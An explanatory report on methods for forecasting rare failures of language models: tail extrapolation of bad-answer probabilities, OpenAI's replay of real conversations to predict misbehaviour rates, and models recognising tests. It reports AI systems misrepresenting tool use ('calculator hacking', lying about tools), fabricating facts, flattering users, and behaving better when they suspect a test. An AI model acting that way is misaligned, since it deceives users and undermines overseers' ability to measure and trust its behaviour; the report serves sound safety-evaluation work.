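Rare faults are much harder to find. If a model fails once in a million queries, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Even if all 10,000 tests pass, the 3/*n* rule only puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Running a billion tests is impractical, so developers need to learn more from each one.

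### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get thousands of safe answers and then a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of this. They estimate the chance that each query will get a bad answer, instead of recording whether one answer happened to be bad. Their method has five steps:

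1. Collect a sample of queries like those the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each query's chance *p* of a bad answer, either by generating many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular bad answer.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
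5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The method assumes that the highest scores thin out at a steady exponential rate, as they do in the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extremes such as floods. It follows that for the riskiest query in *n*,

−log p = C / nᵏ

where the fitted line supplies *C* and *k*. Suppose that *k* is 0.15, so that −log *p* halves whenever *n* grows a hundredfold. If the riskiest query in 1,000 gets a bad answer one time in 10,000, the riskiest in 100,000 will get one about one time in 100, and the riskiest in 10 million about one time in 10. Averaged over all queries, this fault appears about once in a million answers. A tester who put each of 1,000 queries to the model once would almost certainly miss it.

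Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The definition of failure used for deployed systems excludes such deliberate misuse, but the statistics are the same. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors that large may not matter much in practice. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

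In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that indicated a bad answer. Their forecasts of whether any query would get a bad answer more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also gave a model 100,000 different job descriptions and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. But on questions where the small test had shown no bad choices, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

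The line depends on only ten queries, so an unrepresentative sample can skew it. The sample may also miss rare queries that cause failures. If one query in 50,000 contains an unusual trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including it, and the other queries may not reveal it. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' queries change after release, and they point out that attackers adapt. They checked their forecasts against larger sets of machine-written queries, at most a thousand times the size of the test, and not against a real release.

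### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has forecast how often its models would misbehave after release and compared the forecasts with what happened. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and a colleague described tests built from production data in a December 2025 post. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) then evaluated the approach on models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted the replies that fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as the forecast for the rate after release.

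The clearest success was retrospective. GPT-5.1 had a new fault, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking: it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found this before release. They already knew about the fault when they checked, and it was fairly common, so this is only modest evidence that the audit would find the next fault.

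For GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The table shows five of the 20 categories, in bad replies per 100,000:

| | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
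| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent because it picked up a threefold increase in the rate that nothing in the previous model's record would have shown. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, even though the researchers knew this fault well and were looking for it. Overall, 15 of the 20 forecasts came within a factor of two of the observed rate, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have come that close on 13. In their planned statistical test, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that their forecasts beat this assumption on average.

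Replaying conversations is more useful when behaviour changes. Across three releases, it correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that earlier models handled badly, got 7 of the 13 right. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as hate and violence, and most of the cases come from releases that the researchers studied afterwards. The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the method and filed the forecasts shown in the table on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone looked at the results.

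Most of the largest errors arose because the replay software did not match the software that ran ChatGPT. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect match, their worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software. The researchers have also begun to replay the work of coding agents, which is harder because an agent's commands change files and contact other services. A second model generates plausible responses to those commands, using a copy of the original code. With that access, it produced runs that a third model could not distinguish from real ones.

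Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026). The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at roughly the rate seen in real use. The predictions were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

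### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations has another advantage, which is that they don't look like tests. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, a tester will measure a rate of

0.2 × 5% = 1%

and the rate after release will be close to 5%. More tests of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

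Current models can recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each standard test as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. These figures measure what the model can detect when asked. Its written reasoning is better evidence of what it considers unprompted. That reasoning mentioned being tested in 27% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

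Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, describes second-hand an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it less often mentioned being tested. Its measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The alteration can have side effects, so the increase may not all be due to lower awareness.

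Training can make a model better at recognizing when it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research says that some of the alignment training his team gave OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its awareness of tests. A model that scores better after such training may have become safer or better at spotting the test.

### Forecasts by people and machines

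OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 are scored forecasts of AI failures. The team predicted a rate for each category, chose a scoring rule in advance and then counted the failures. Forecasting platforms score predictions about world events in a similar way, and AI systems have recently become good at making them. On the platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another set of questions.

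Nearly all the warnings about trading programs, recommenders and chatbots had the same weakness: they did not include probabilities. To help with this, a developer could have bots assign a probability to every entry in a hazard list, then investigate the most likely hazards first.

The near-tie is much weaker evidence that bots can forecast rare failures. Suppose a tournament has 300 questions, each about a failure with a chance of one in 1,000. There is a 74% chance that none of the failures happens. If none does, a forecaster who gave each failure one chance in 10,000 would score slightly better than one who gave the correct odds. It would take many seasons to find out which forecaster was right.

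EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million forecasting questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Tests that models outgrow

The damage a failure can do depends partly on the model's abilities, which are also becoming hard to test. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes about half the time, in hours of skilled human work, and calls this the model's "time horizon". Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model can do nearly all of them, the test can't measure how much better the next model is.

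In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. But the margin of error on that 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

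Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons have a further problem. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second, higher threshold for biological risk. Part of the evidence came from teams of experts who used the model to work on difficult problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

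The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts the method. He expects scores to rise gradually until someone works out how to get around the models' remaining weaknesses, and then to jump. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". His argument is strong because a user could discover such a workaround months after release, with no change to the model. He also asks Anthropic what score would have crossed the threshold. Unless Anthropic states that score in advance, nobody can later check whether the test gave the right answer.

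### Failures that nobody has named

Most of these methods require someone to specify a failure in advance. Jones and colleagues must define the bad answer before they can estimate its probability, and a forecasting platform needs a question. Standard safety tests have the same limit. OpenAI describes them as aimed at risks people have already encountered or predicted.

Replaying conversations is the exception, because an auditor can read the replies without a list of failures to look for. It might have exposed emergent misalignment, which nobody had predicted but a few questions unrelated to the fine-tuning could bring out. A flattering model like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would probably have flattered people in the replays too, but somebody would still have had to consider that a fault.

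Even so, a fault has to be fairly common to be found this way. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies after its release, they found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming they would notice any fault that appeared at least ten times, they had calculated beforehand that the audit could reliably detect only faults that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. A fault slightly rarer than that would still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

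METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which might have helped developers decide what to test for, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
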